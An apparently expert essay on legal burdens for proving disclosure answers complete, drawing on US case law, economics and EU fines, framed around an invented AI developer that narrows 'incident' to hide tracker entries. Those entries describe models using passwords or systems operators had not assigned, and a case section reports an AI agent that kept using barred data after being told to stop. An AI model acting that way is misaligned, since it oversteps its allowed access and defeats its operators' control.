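In *Greer v. Moon* (D. Utah, March 2025), the rule protected an individual. Russell Greer, who had no lawyer, was suing the publisher of the website Kiwi Farms over copyright. The defendants demanded all documents about records he had lost or deleted since July 2020, and about his efforts to recover them. Greer had already said he had lost both his laptops. Judge Bennett called the rest speculation. Greer had searched, produced what he could find and explained what was gone. The defendants could look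 up his old lawsuits in public databases.

These decisions reflect the difficulty of proving a negative. Greer could not have proved that no other relevant email existed anywhere, and neither could a company with fifty thousand employees. If the holder lost whenever it failed to prove this, a requester could win by asking for something that never existed. But a holder can describe how it searched. In *Fleming*, the plaintiff asked which search terms Escort had used, where it had looked and what period it had covered. Escort refused to answer, and the judge ordered it to, because otherwise neither he nor Fleming could evaluate its claim that it had produced everything.

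### Why a sanction requires more proof

Once a court has ordered a fuller answer, the requester may need stronger evidence to punish a holder that disobeys. US federal courts generally require clear and convincing evidence of civil contempt. This is a heavier burden than in the East St. Louis case, where Dugan only had to find that fault was more likely than not before entering default judgment.

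The order must also be clear enough to obey. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court considered creditors who tried to collect legal fees from a man after a bankruptcy court discharged his debts. Justice Breyer drew on the traditional rules for injunctions (Mann 2019, *Justices reject subjective standard on sanctions for violating the bankruptcy discharge*). Under those rules, a court should not hold a party in contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether its conduct was wrongful. Because Breyer relied on general contempt principles, the reasoning extends fairly naturally beyond bankruptcy.

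The doubt has to be reasonable. The appeals court had excused any creditor who sincerely believed it was complying, however unreasonable the belief, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. That helps requesters considerably, because they don't have to prove what the company's lawyers privately thought. Courts may still reduce a sanction for good faith or impose one for bad faith.

If a court orders the developer with twelve tracker entries to report every "incident" without defining the word, the developer could argue that there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the seven entries it calls anomalies were covered. It could not argue this if the order covered every event in which a model used a connection, password or system that its operators had not assigned to it. The rule protects a holder from punishment for the requester's vagueness, which seems right. But it also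 gives the developer a reason to leave an ambiguity unresolved, since only the developer knows that seven entries depend on it.

One remedy would be to make holders ask the judge before acting on a doubtful reading. Taggart's lawyers proposed something similar for creditors, but Breyer rejected it because it would add a great deal of litigation in the federal courts. That objection carries less weight for a disclosure order, because a judge is already handling the dispute and a short letter might settle the question.

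#### True answers that mislead

Criminal law gives the holder even more room to answer narrowly. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified in 1966 at a hearing about his company's debts. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he left out a personal account he had held in Geneva for nearly five years.

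A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 1973. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and that Bronston believed what he said. One further question from an alert lawyer would have exposed the evasion. Burger put the burden "on the questioner to pin the witness down", even where the witness was probably trying to mislead. Honest people under pressure often give answers that miss the question, and some would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what an answer implied. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for prosecutors, therefore treats the witness's belief in the answer as the issue for the jury, not any intention to mislead.

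Much of this reasoning does not apply to a company's written answer. A legal department that has thirty days to reply is not under the pressure of a live examination. Burger also assumed that the lawyer could hear that the answer had not addressed the question and would ask again. A developer that reports one incident appears to have answered the question, and nothing in the reply would prompt a follow-up.

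Burger himself distinguished testimony from fraud. Fraud law punishes people who create a false impression with true statements, he noted, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, whereas lawyers largely control what testimony comes out in a courtroom. A company that responds to a subpoena in writing chooses and arranges its own statements. Burger also quoted Montesquieu, who thought England could punish perjury less severely than France because an English defendant could call witnesses to contradict a false one. That leniency depended on someone being able to contradict the lie, and an authority that has only the developer's account of an internal test may have no such witness.

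*Bronston* also gives less protection to an answer that understates a number. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who entered a shop fifty times and admitted to five. Burger doubted that such an answer was even "technically true". If a developer was asked how many incidents there were and swore to one when its own tracker listed twelve, it could not rely much on *Bronston* and would have to defend its answer by its definition of an incident.

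### Demands meant to punish or intimidate

A requester may care less about the answer than about the trouble the demand will cause. This is probably the most serious reason for caution about making demands easier to enforce, and two recent disputes show that the risk is real.

In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the agency sought, among much else, the group's budgets and all its studies of social-media advertising, with the data and code needed to reproduce them. Media Matters sued, claiming that the FTC was retaliating for the group's reporting on Elon Musk and his platform X. According to Media Matters, a district judge blocked enforcement in August after finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus".

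The appeals court refused in October to suspend that ruling. Judge Walker dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*. The FTC warned that the injunction could damage government investigations more broadly. In April 2026 the agency withdrew the demand, along with its demands to two other organisations that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). By then it had settled related claims against major advertisers. Federal courts in Washington had also temporarily blocked investigations of Media Matters by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

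The other dispute reached the Supreme Court. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, while investigating whether it had misled people. First Choice challenged the subpoena in federal court. In April 2026 the justices ruled unanimously that the demand had already harmed First Choice, although no state court had yet ordered it to comply. According to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026), Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names can discourage people from giving even if only officials will see the list. He compared the subpoena to Alabama's attempts in the 1950s to obtain information from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

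The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) returned the case to the federal appeals court for New Jersey. First Choice won the right to sue over the subpoena, but the ruling does not decide the underlying case, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Supreme Court sides with anti-abortion center raising First Amendment fears* noted. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, had backed First Choice's free-speech concerns.

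The decision weakens the FTC's position in the Fully Accountable dispute that a recipient must wait for the agency to go to court. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls it a potentially powerful new tool for recipients, especially where a demand burdens speech or association. Media Matters similarly argued that the ruling supported a court's power to block an FTC demand before the agency tried to enforce it, according to *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026).

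An AI developer would find *First Choice* harder to use because a list of security incidents doesn't reveal who supports a cause. The developer would have to identify some other protected right. A retaliation claim might be stronger if officials had publicly attacked the company for its political statements shortly before sending the demand.

Both disputes were about whether an authority could make its demand at all. A court can stop a retaliatory demand without deciding who must prove that an answer to a legitimate one is complete. But if the recipient had to prove completeness, a hostile official could prolong the demand indefinitely by rejecting the proof each time. People who want to put more of the burden on recipients therefore have good reason to support letting them go to court early.

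### What the holder may lawfully withhold

Some gaps in an answer are lawful. Investigating a holder's search can also intrude on confidential material, which is another reason courts hesitate to order an investigation.

Privilege is the most common obstacle. Lawyers often develop search terms by reading documents and interviewing witnesses, so a list of terms may reveal how they see the case. For this reason, Rodriguez and Horan advise judges to be careful when asking a party to explain its search. But a company that relies too heavily on privilege can provoke the suspicion it wants to avoid. In *Burnett v. Ford Motor Co.*, Ford admitted that its employees had searched in different ways and with some limits, then refused to say what the differences were. The judge said this secrecy led to scepticism about how thorough the search had been.

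Trade secrets and security matter most when a requester wants to inspect the holder's computers directly. Sedona lists risks including exposure of trade secrets and personnel files, damage to unstable systems and a data breach. A frontier developer has unusually good grounds to object to the risk of a breach, since a thief who copied its model files could take years of work. Judges can reduce some of these risks. The trial judge in *Shipman* had planned for the examiner to give a list of file names only to Shipman's lawyer, who could object before Shelton's side saw anything. That arrangement is sensible for confidentiality, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a breach while the examiner has the machines.

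User privacy is a weaker ground for resisting disclosure, at least when the data is anonymised. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs over OpenAI's privacy objections.

US companies cannot withhold records as incriminating, as Gibson noted in *Brovelli*, because US courts apply the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination only to human beings. The courts have long reasoned that a government that allows corporations to exist may inspect how they use their powers. An engineer may still refuse to testify about crimes she may have committed herself.

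European law gives companies part of this protection. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission cannot make a company admit a competition offence in its answers, because the Commission has to prove the offence itself. If the same limit applies under the AI Act, a developer might refuse to say whether it had broken its safety obligations but would have to hand over the tracker. The Commission's first requests under the Act are too recent for a court to have settled the point.

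None of these protections requires secrecy about the gap itself, which is why Alabama could tell OpenAI to list whatever it withholds.

### Which holders benefit

The rule works well for someone like Greer, or for the defendants in *Castle*, who paid an outside firm to run their opponent's search terms. Both had made a reasonable effort, and further inquiry would mostly have cost them money. The rule also restrains a requester who wants to make the lawsuit too expensive to continue.

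Requiring the requester to prove the answer incomplete works badly when nothing in the answer shows that something is missing. A holder that produces almost nothing, as Escort did, immediately looks suspicious. But if the developer in the invented example sends ten thousand pages about its one admitted incident, its search will look diligent whether or not it was. The authority is then closer to the position of the plaintiff in *Memry*, and worse off in one respect, because it can't name even two missing emails.

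The rule can also favour less candid developers. A developer that hands over a redacted tracker gives the authority the specific sign of a gap that courts look for. If it sends only a blog post, the authority has almost nothing to take to a judge. The court in *Shipman* did not want to discourage people from producing documents late, and by the same reasoning a court should worry about a rule that makes a redacted tracker riskier to send than a blog post.

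Requesters usually overcome this problem with information from another source. The Muellers had messages from the housing authority, and other plaintiffs have relied on former employees or on witnesses who contradicted each other under oath. An authority investigating an AI developer can often take testimony too, but it has to know which engineer to question.

Rodriguez and Horan suggest an easy improvement that keeps the burden of proof on the requester. A judge told that a production is incomplete can require someone at the company who knows the facts to swear that nothing responsive remains and, in suitable cases, to describe the search, much as Dugan ordered in East St. Louis.

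How much this would reveal depends on what the statement must cover. Fleming's questions about search terms, places and dates would expose only the choices that removed two of the developer's eleven missing events. The company had excluded the other nine earlier, when it decided what "incident" and "authorised" meant, so the judge would also have to ask how it had read the demand.

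## The view that the holder of the information must prove the answer complete

Requiring the holder to describe its search under oath already makes it partly responsible for showing that its answer is complete. On a more demanding view, the holder should be fully responsible, and an answer it can't support should count as inadequate even when the requester can't name a missing document.

The main argument is that the holder can easily check whether its answer is complete. In the invented example, an engineer at the developer could open the tracker and count twelve entries in a minute, while the authority could spend a year without learning that the tracker exists. Another argument is that if the developer had to show that its answer was complete, the vagueness of "incident" would count against it, so its lawyers would probably ask the authority what the word meant.

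How harsh this rule would be depends on what "prove" means. Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, the duty to bring some evidence on a point, from a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the judge. A developer could meet a burden of production by sending an engineer to explain where she searched and what she found. Under a burden of persuasion, the developer would lose if the judge was still unsure whether she had missed something. US law makes holders produce evidence in several situations, but it rarely makes them lose because the judge still has doubts.

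### What the holder already has to vouch for

A lawyer who signs a response after a reasonable inquiry does not always certify that it is complete. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the signature certifies that a document is "complete and correct" only if the document is one of the automatic disclosures that each side owes the other. The signature on an answer to a request certifies less. The court in *Taylor v. Trigeno* said it certifies that the response follows the rules and existing law, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is reasonable given the importance of the issue, but the court did not list completeness. The drafters' note, quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, comes closer to requiring completeness, because it treats the signature as a promise that the lawyer made a reasonable effort to get everything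 responsive from the client.

Requesters sometimes ask for a stronger promise, a certification that discovery is complete. McConnell (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, called this demand "both an insult and a departure from the Rules". He has a point about the text of the Rules, but judges do not always read it so strictly. In *Grullon v. Lewis*, the court applied the words "complete and correct" to an ordinary discovery response and held that lawyers must ensure their clients' productions are complete and accurate. According to EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight*, the lawyers had broken Rule 26(g) by letting their clients search for themselves.

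A holder's duty to say whether it is withholding anything because of an objection goes further in one respect, since the holder must reveal a gap before anyone has found it. A privilege log like the one Alabama demanded from OpenAI does this document by document. But both requirements apply only to material that the holder accepts is responsive. A developer that has defined "incident" to exclude seven events does not think it is withholding them, so it would not declare or log them.

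Freedom-of-information law puts much more of the burden on the holder, here a government agency. If a requester sues because a US agency has found too little, the agency has to show that its search was adequate, normally with a detailed affidavit in which an official explains which files the staff searched and how. The agency does not have to prove that no other record exists. Still, the requester starts in a better position than Fleming did against Escort, because the agency has to describe its search even if the requester hasn't first shown that the production is suspiciously small.

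This does not always end the argument. In *Davis Wright Tremaine LLP v. United States Customs and Border Protection*, a law firm that had won an order requiring the agency to search again for records told the judge that the agency had disobeyed it and should have to explain why it was not in contempt. The agency replied that it had complied and that the firm was simply unhappy with what the search had found.

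### A holder that says it cannot comply

The holder's burden is clearest when a court has ordered disclosure and the holder says it can't obey. In January 1979 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, summoned Rylander, the president of two companies, to produce their books. He avoided being served with court papers until November, when a marshal handed him the fourth order to explain himself. He missed the hearing but sent the court an unsworn letter claiming he had nothing to do with either company. The judge ordered him to produce the books.

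At a contempt hearing in October 1980, Rylander swore that he did not have the books and had not given them to anyone else. He refused to answer the government's questions about this, citing his privilege against self-incrimination. The trial judge held him in contempt. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that after his denial the government had to produce evidence that the books existed and that he had them.

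In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the trial judge. Justice Rehnquist accepted that a court should not use civil contempt to demand the impossible. But a person who pleads impossibility has the burden of producing evidence for it. Rylander had not met that burden, because the judge could disregard a sworn denial on which nobody had been able to cross-examine him. The privilege against self-incrimination might excuse his silence, but it was no substitute for evidence. The earlier order also created a presumption that he still had the books. If he had never had them, he should have said so before the court made the order. Rehnquist repeated a warning that a subpoena is not an invitation to "a game of hare and hounds" in which the witness testifies only when cornered.

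Justice Marshall dissented, objecting that the trial judge had found only that Rylander once had the books, and that the Supreme Court was itself supplying the finding that he still had them. The risk he saw is serious for an individual, who could be jailed for failing to hand over something that is gone. It is smaller for a company, which has no privilege against self-incrimination and can usually send someone to explain what happened to its records.

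In a developer's case, the most useful part of *Rylander* is the point about cross-examination. If the developer tells a court that it cannot search its transcripts, somebody who knows the systems should have to answer questions about them, and a lawyer's letter should not be enough. But the required evidence can be modest. In a 1981 decision quoted in Alexi's *What is the burden of producing evidence for the purposes of contempt?*, a federal appeals court accepted that a witness could meet the burden by testifying that he did not remember the events. That seems fair for a witness who has only his memory to rely on, but a company can consult its files.

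Judges sometimes reject claims that a party was unable to comply. In a lawsuit over immigration raids in Southern California, Judge Frimpong held the US Department of Homeland Security in civil contempt for withholding copies of the data on agents' phones. Law & Crime reported that she found clear and convincing evidence of intentional disobedience and no sign that the department had been unable to comply.

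*Rylander* is less helpful against a narrow answer. The order in that case identified the books of two companies, which presumably had books of some kind. If a court orders a developer to produce its incident tracker, the developer must likewise hand it over or show why it cannot. But if the order covers "all incidents" and the developer reports one, the developer is claiming to have obeyed rather than pleading inability, and the requester must still prove that it did not obey.

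### Vercel's incomplete answer to a search warrant

A dispute that ended in June 2026 was closer to the problem of narrow answers. Vercel, a company that turns its customers' source code into live websites, received a federal search warrant for one customer's account on 13 August 2025 and had 14 days to respond. According to the agreed facts in the Justice Department's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026), Vercel did nothing to preserve the account, and three days later the customer deleted it. The data then stayed in a "deletion queue" under Vercel's control for 30 days.

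On 24 August Vercel's outside lawyers reported that the company had made a "reasonably diligent search" with its standard tools and found nothing. After the government asked it to look again, Vercel produced some records that the customer had not deleted. On 6 September it said it could not produce any more. If the queue worked as described, the deleted data was still there on both dates and would have stayed until about 15 September. By 17 October Vercel was saying the data was gone.

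The government asked for a contempt hearing in November. A Vercel software engineer testified in December, and on 2 February 2026 Magistrate Judge Carson found a prima facie case of contempt, which means the government had shown enough to require an answer. He ordered Vercel to appear before a district judge and explain why it should not be held in contempt. Three days later the company produced source code and related files that it had believed it did not have. It had found them on an internal system separate from the one that runs its customers' websites.

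Vercel seems to have believed that the records were deleted, as it had said. The Justice Department's press release, *Contempt Proceedings for Failure to Comply with a Search Warrant Conclude*, acknowledges this, although it also quotes a federal prosecutor who called the withholding a "poor choice". According to the agreed facts, the failure occurred because Vercel's tools did not let the employees who answered warrants reach the deletion queue or certain kinds of content, even though the company itself could.

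Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* concludes that a company's good-faith effort is not enough if its response is incomplete or it failed to keep data it should have kept. This is a law firm's reading of the government's position, and no judge adopted it. Vercel agreed to pay the government's fees and costs, and the case ended before the district judge decided whether the company was in contempt.

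Supporters of a heavier burden on holders can fairly point out that Vercel found nothing more during months of correspondence, then found the files within three days of an order to explain itself. But the order also threatened a sanction, and that threat may have made the company look harder. Unlike most requesters, the government could ask for contempt without first winning a motion to compel, because a search warrant is already a court order.

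A company that is openly late can be penalized much more heavily. Pan (2023) recounted that a district court held Twitter in contempt and sanctioned it $350,000 for completing its response to a warrant for Donald Trump's account three days after a court-ordered deadline. Nobody needed an engineer's testimony to see that Twitter had missed the deadline. Vercel finished more than five months late and paid only costs, though the comparison is rough because Vercel settled and Twitter had fought the order barring it from telling anyone about the warrant.

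### "We do not know what our agents did"

A developer could tell an authority, much as Vercel first told the government, that it has searched with its usual tools and does not know what else its agents did. This could well be sincere, since an agent may take thousands of steps during a test and the developer may have stored them all without anyone reading them.

A California trade-secrets case offers an analogy, although it concerned an injunction rather than a demand for information. Capconvert, a marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown over a competing business. It obtained a temporary order barring him from using its information or any AI agent he had developed, trained or prompted with that information. His agents kept using Capconvert's data. Brown said he had told the agent to stop working and disable all its scheduled jobs, and that what remained was a "background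 process".

In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that Brown had violated the order. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the judge held that the distinction between Brown's own conduct and the agent's "rings hollow", because the order made him responsible for not using such agents. Brown also argued that he was only a layperson. The judge replied that a litigant cannot very well make a technical argument about how he complied while admitting that he lacks the expertise to make it. The judge also noted that nothing showed Brown had consulted an expert.

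The analogy is imperfect because a developer's knowledge matters in a way that Brown's did not. Brown breached a ban as soon as his agents used the data, whatever he knew. A developer breaches a disclosure order by failing to report what it knows or could reasonably find out, not merely because an agent misbehaves. The judge's remark about expertise applies more easily to developers. A frontier developer has technical experts to consult, so its legal department should at least ask the engineers who built the system before claiming that nobody can search the transcripts.

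Asking the agents is unlikely to settle the matter. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, describes a document from an earlier stage of the case, apparently a prompt in which Brown accused an AI agent of breaking its most important rule on 26 February. Another agent's output contradicted the claim that any such access had occurred. Logs are better evidence than an agent's later account, and ComplexDiscovery reported in August 2026 that logs were becoming an issue in discovery.

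"We do not know" therefore seems an adequate answer only if the developer explains why. A developer that never recorded what its agents did should say so, and say when it learned of the problem. If it has logs that nobody has read, the authority can reasonably ask it to read them, starting with those from the tests most likely to have gone wrong. If engineers have read the logs and still cannot tell whether an agent was authorised to use a password, the developer should report the event and say that it is unsure.

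### What silence implies

Everything described so far relies on a judge to make the holder explain itself. Economists have described a situation in which the holder would disclose without an order, because the reader assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent. The same reasoning explains the appeal of an adverse inference, although US courts draw one from lost electronic data only after finding that the party who lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

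Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose four developers have had 0, 1, 5 and 20 incidents. Each can prove its number to a regulator or stay silent, and each wants the regulator to think its number is low. The regulator knows the four numbers but not which developer has which.

If all four stay silent, the regulator's best estimate for each is the average, 6.5. The developers with 0, 1 and 5 incidents can all improve on that estimate by proving their own numbers. Even if only the developers with 0 and 1 did so, the average for the remaining two would rise to 12.5, giving the developer with 5 incidents even more reason to disclose. Once it does, the regulator knows that the silent developer has 20, so that developer is no better or worse off for staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

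Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general result about a salesman who may be vague but may not lie. To adapt his proof to the developers, let *x* be a developer's true number and *g(x)* the number that the regulator infers from its report. The developer could always prove *x*, so it will not choose a report that makes it look worse, and *g(x)* is never higher than *x*. A regulator that understands the developers' motives will be right on average, so the average of *g(x)* must equal the average of *x*, which is 6.5 here. Since *g(x)* is never higher than *x* and their averages match, *g(x)* must equal *x* for every developer.

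The result applies to narrow answers as well as silence. Milgrom's buyer hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard and concludes that it only just meets it. A regulator who reasoned the same way would treat "we had at least one incident" as an admission of the worst case, 20 incidents. A developer with 5 incidents would then gain nothing from careful phrasing.

However, the theory assumes that a developer can prove its report is complete. Milgrom acknowledged that in his model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An authority reading a developer's answer cannot verify that statement. A developer with one incident can prove that the incident happened, but its honest answer of "one" looks the same as the answer of a developer hiding nineteen more. If the authority assumes the worst of both, the honest developer gets no credit for its honesty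 and has no reason to disclose. So the theory supports a penalty for silence only where there is some way to check completeness.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the developer has the information. Suppose half of all developers kept no logs and have nothing to report, though their true numbers follow the same pattern as everyone else's. The other half know their numbers, and those with 0, 1 or 5 incidents still disclose. The silent group consists of the developers without logs, who average 6.5 incidents, and the developers who know they had 20. There are four times as many without logs, so the whole group averages 9.2. A regulator who can't tell the two kinds of developer apart would therefore estimate 9.2 incidents for a developer that had 20.

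This gives a developer that expects bad results a reason not to keep logs, or to claim that it has none. Jin, Luca and Martin, whose experiment is described next, cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid testing their own products so that nobody can later ask for the results. A presumption against silent developers would need to come with a duty to keep records, or it would put developers who kept good logs at a disadvantage.

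### Readers who were not sceptical enough

The last assumption is that the reader treats silence with enough suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants played 45 rounds in randomly matched pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or leave the message blank. The other player, the reader, then guessed the number. Readers earned more when their guesses were closer to the truth, and senders earned more when the guesses were higher.

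Higher numbers were better here, so a 1 corresponds to the developer with 20 incidents. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and readers should guess 1 whenever the message is blank. Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s.

When the message was blank, readers who received no feedback guessed 2.24 on average if they kept the same role throughout and 2.28 if they switched roles, so a sender with a 2 did better by staying silent. Readers seem to have underestimated how many senders with middling numbers would report them. Among players who switched roles without feedback, the average guess was that senders had reported 27.7% of 2s, when the true rate was 42.6%.

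Several changes that might have made readers warier had little or no effect. Playing the sender's part made little difference. Readers who played one more round for ten times the usual payoff lost about as much, in proportion, as before. Showing players how often senders had reported each number did not lower their guesses. When 84 other people played with numbers from 1 to 10, they also guessed too high after a blank message, with an average guess of 3.4 against a true average of 2.6.

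Telling players the true number after every round lowered the average guess after a blank message to 1.90 over the whole experiment, and readers hardly overestimated in the last 15 rounds.

An authority rarely gets such feedback. Like the readers who never found out how wrong they were, it may not learn what a narrow answer left out unless an employee talks or a victim comes forward, perhaps years later. Professional investigators are probably more suspicious than undergraduates playing for about $27, but the experiment can't show how much more. Silence was also easy to interpret in the experiment, because every sender knew the number and had chosen whether to reveal it.

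The experiment gives a reason to write the presumption into law instead of leaving it to each official's judgment. An official who must treat an unexplained gap as unfavourable does not need to be good at guessing what the company is hiding. The drawback is that the same rule would apply to a company with an innocent gap.

### Cost, false certificates and proving a negative

Companies most often object to the cost. McConnell's complaint about certificates came from lawsuits that combine many plaintiffs' claims, where he says discovery is especially difficult, one-sided and expensive. A plaintiff with few records of her own can make a company search for years without facing a comparable burden. If the company also had to prove it had found everything, it might have to search systems that almost certainly contain nothing relevant.

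The holder can answer part of this objection because it knows which systems are worth searching. A court could also begin with records that the company already keeps for its own use. An incident tracker takes little effort to produce, and a developer that has one can't plausibly claim that it would be too hard to find. Reading millions of transcripts would take far more work, and the Vercel case offers little evidence of how much, because it concerned a single account. For transcripts, the requester should probably have to accept a sample or give a reason for wanting more.

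Another objection is that certificates may be false, or true only in the signer's own terms. In one federal lawsuit, a judge ordered the plaintiff, Davis, to provide her phone, computers and any other personal device or account that might contain texts or emails. A later order required her to certify in writing by 17 July 2026 that she had provided all of them. The *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were arguing about her work computer. Her lawyers said that it belonged to her employer and so was not one of "her" "personal" devices. She may have been right, but her opponents could not tell from the certificate that she was leaving it out.

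A developer could just as easily sign a certificate about its "incidents". The better reply is to keep the certificate but require more of it. The signer should also state how the company read the demand and what it excluded, then answer questions about those choices under oath. That would have exposed Davis's work computer at once. It would also be much easier to punish a signer who lied about a definition than one who merely used it.

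The hardest objection, which Greer's lost laptops illustrated, is that nobody can prove a negative, so an honest holder who bears the burden of persuasion could lose. Freedom-of-information cases suggest a workable limit, because they require the agency to prove only that its search was adequate. *Rylander* has a similar limit, since it requires holders to produce evidence that they cannot comply before the government has to respond.

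On balance, the case for making holders produce evidence about their searches is strong, because they have that evidence and courts already require it in some disputes without obvious serious problems. The case for ruling against them whenever doubt remains is much weaker, at least until someone else can check whether an answer is complete. The table lists what each party must show under current US law.

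| Stage | What the holder must do or show | What the requester must show |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a document request in a lawsuit | Give specific grounds and say whether it is withholding anything | Nothing yet |
| Signing a discovery response | Have a lawyer sign after a reasonable inquiry | Nothing yet |
| Disputing whether a discovery response is complete | Usually nothing until the requester points to a gap | Specific evidence that something is missing or that the search was inadequate |
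| Disputing an agency's search under freedom-of-information law | Show that the search was adequate, normally by detailed affidavit | Nothing at first; reasons to doubt the affidavit once the agency has filed it |
| Enforcing an investigative subpoena in court | Raise any objection, including that it does not have the records | Authority to investigate, a sufficiently definite demand and reasonable relevance |
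| Seeking an adverse inference from lost electronic data | Answer the requester's evidence | That the holder should have kept the data, failed to take reasonable steps, and intended to deprive the requester of it |
| Proving civil contempt | Answer the requester's evidence | Clear and convincing evidence that the holder knew of a valid, clear order and disobeyed it |
| Pleading inability in civil contempt | Produce evidence that it cannot comply now | Nothing until the holder has produced that evidence |

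## The view that larger penalties produce fuller answers

Shifting the burden of proof has little effect if the holder loses nothing when its answer turns out to be incomplete. Vercel finished answering a search warrant more than five months late and paid only costs. Regulators in Europe and Australia argue that a poor answer should be an offence even if the company has done nothing else wrong, and that the fine should be large enough to make companies prefer to answer fully.

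There is a good reason to punish a company for hiding evidence even when no other breach is proved. An authority usually asks questions because it does not yet know whether a company has broken the law. If it could punish only the breach, a company that hid the evidence well enough would escape punishment for both the breach and the hiding. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), companies must give correct information in a merger review whether or not it affects the outcome. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, made a broader case in eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*: "Without meaningful transparency, we cannot hold technology companies accountable."

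Regulators also want to fine companies without going to court first. Under earlier British law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) typically had to ask a court to compel a reply in consumer cases, according to an article on Mondaq.

### Five fines for poor answers

Of the five companies in the table, four answered badly and one did not answer at all.

| Company, authority and year | What the authority asked about | What the company left out or got wrong | What the fine punished | Fine | Share of the maximum |
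|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, European Commission, 2017 | Whether it could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically | It said it could not do so reliably, although the technical means existed and its staff knew | A misleading answer | €110 million | About half |
| General Electric, European Commission, 2019 | Products in development | A 12-megawatt offshore wind turbine | An incorrect answer | €52 million | About 5% |
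| Sigma-Aldrich, European Commission, 2021 | Research projects and agreements | A "smart" bottle cap | A misleading answer | €7.5 million | Unexplained, under a cap of 1% of turnover |
| Euro Car Parks, UK CMA, 2025 | Information for deciding whether to open a case | Everything | Silence | £473,000 | 75% |
| X Corp, Federal Court of Australia, 2026 | Measures against child sexual abuse material | Five items unanswered and 25 answered only in part | An incomplete answer | A$650,000 | About 95% |

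General Electric (GE) asked the European Commission in January 2017 to approve its purchase of LM Wind Power, which made turbine blades for GE's competitors. The Commission wanted to know whether GE might stop supplying those competitors, which depended partly on what turbines GE itself planned to sell. On the standard notification form, GE wrote that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. According to the Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019), GE was developing a 12-megawatt turbine and already marketing it.

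GE had not kept the idea entirely secret. Five days after filing the form, its counsel sent an analysis of what might happen if GE built a "hypothetical 10-12MW turbine". On 20 January GE told the Commission about French public funding for research on a larger turbine, which it described as a small share of the money needed. Later that day a customer wrote to the Commission, unprompted, to say GE had shown it the technology and the plans for bringing it to market. GE withdrew the form, filed a corrected one and received approval in March.

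The Commission found that GE had been negligent. GE had filled in such forms before, officials had repeatedly asked about its plans, and it had described its competitors' future turbines at length in the same sections. The Commission accepted GE's argument that the error had not affected the merger decision, but still fined the company.

Sigma-Aldrich's answers look most like the narrow answers discussed so far. To win approval for its takeover by the German company Merck in 2015, it had to sell part of its European laboratory-chemicals business, including the related research. Sigma-Aldrich and a Swiss partner were developing a bottle cap, called iCap, that exchanged data with laboratory instruments. The Commission asked whether Sigma-Aldrich had any agreements with third parties for research related to these chemicals. It replied that it had no "formal" agreements for its "current" products,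 which was true in a very literal sense because iCap was not yet on sale.

In *Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?*, Vande Walle (2022) reconstructs how the company probably reached this answer. It first identified iCap as relevant. Then, after a conference call that included specialist competition lawyers, it apparently decided to treat iCap as research into packaging rather than products. It never told the Commission about this distinction.

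The invented developer did much the same with the word "incident". In an American perjury trial, Sigma-Aldrich might have relied on *Bronston*. The Commission found its answers misleading, essentially because the company had not disclosed the limits it was applying and had answered a different question from the one asked. The European Commission's *Case M.8181* (2021) shows that both of the Commission's requests were simple requests, and the rules on those do not mention incomplete answers. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the Commission can treat an answer as misleading when a company has narrowed it without saying so.

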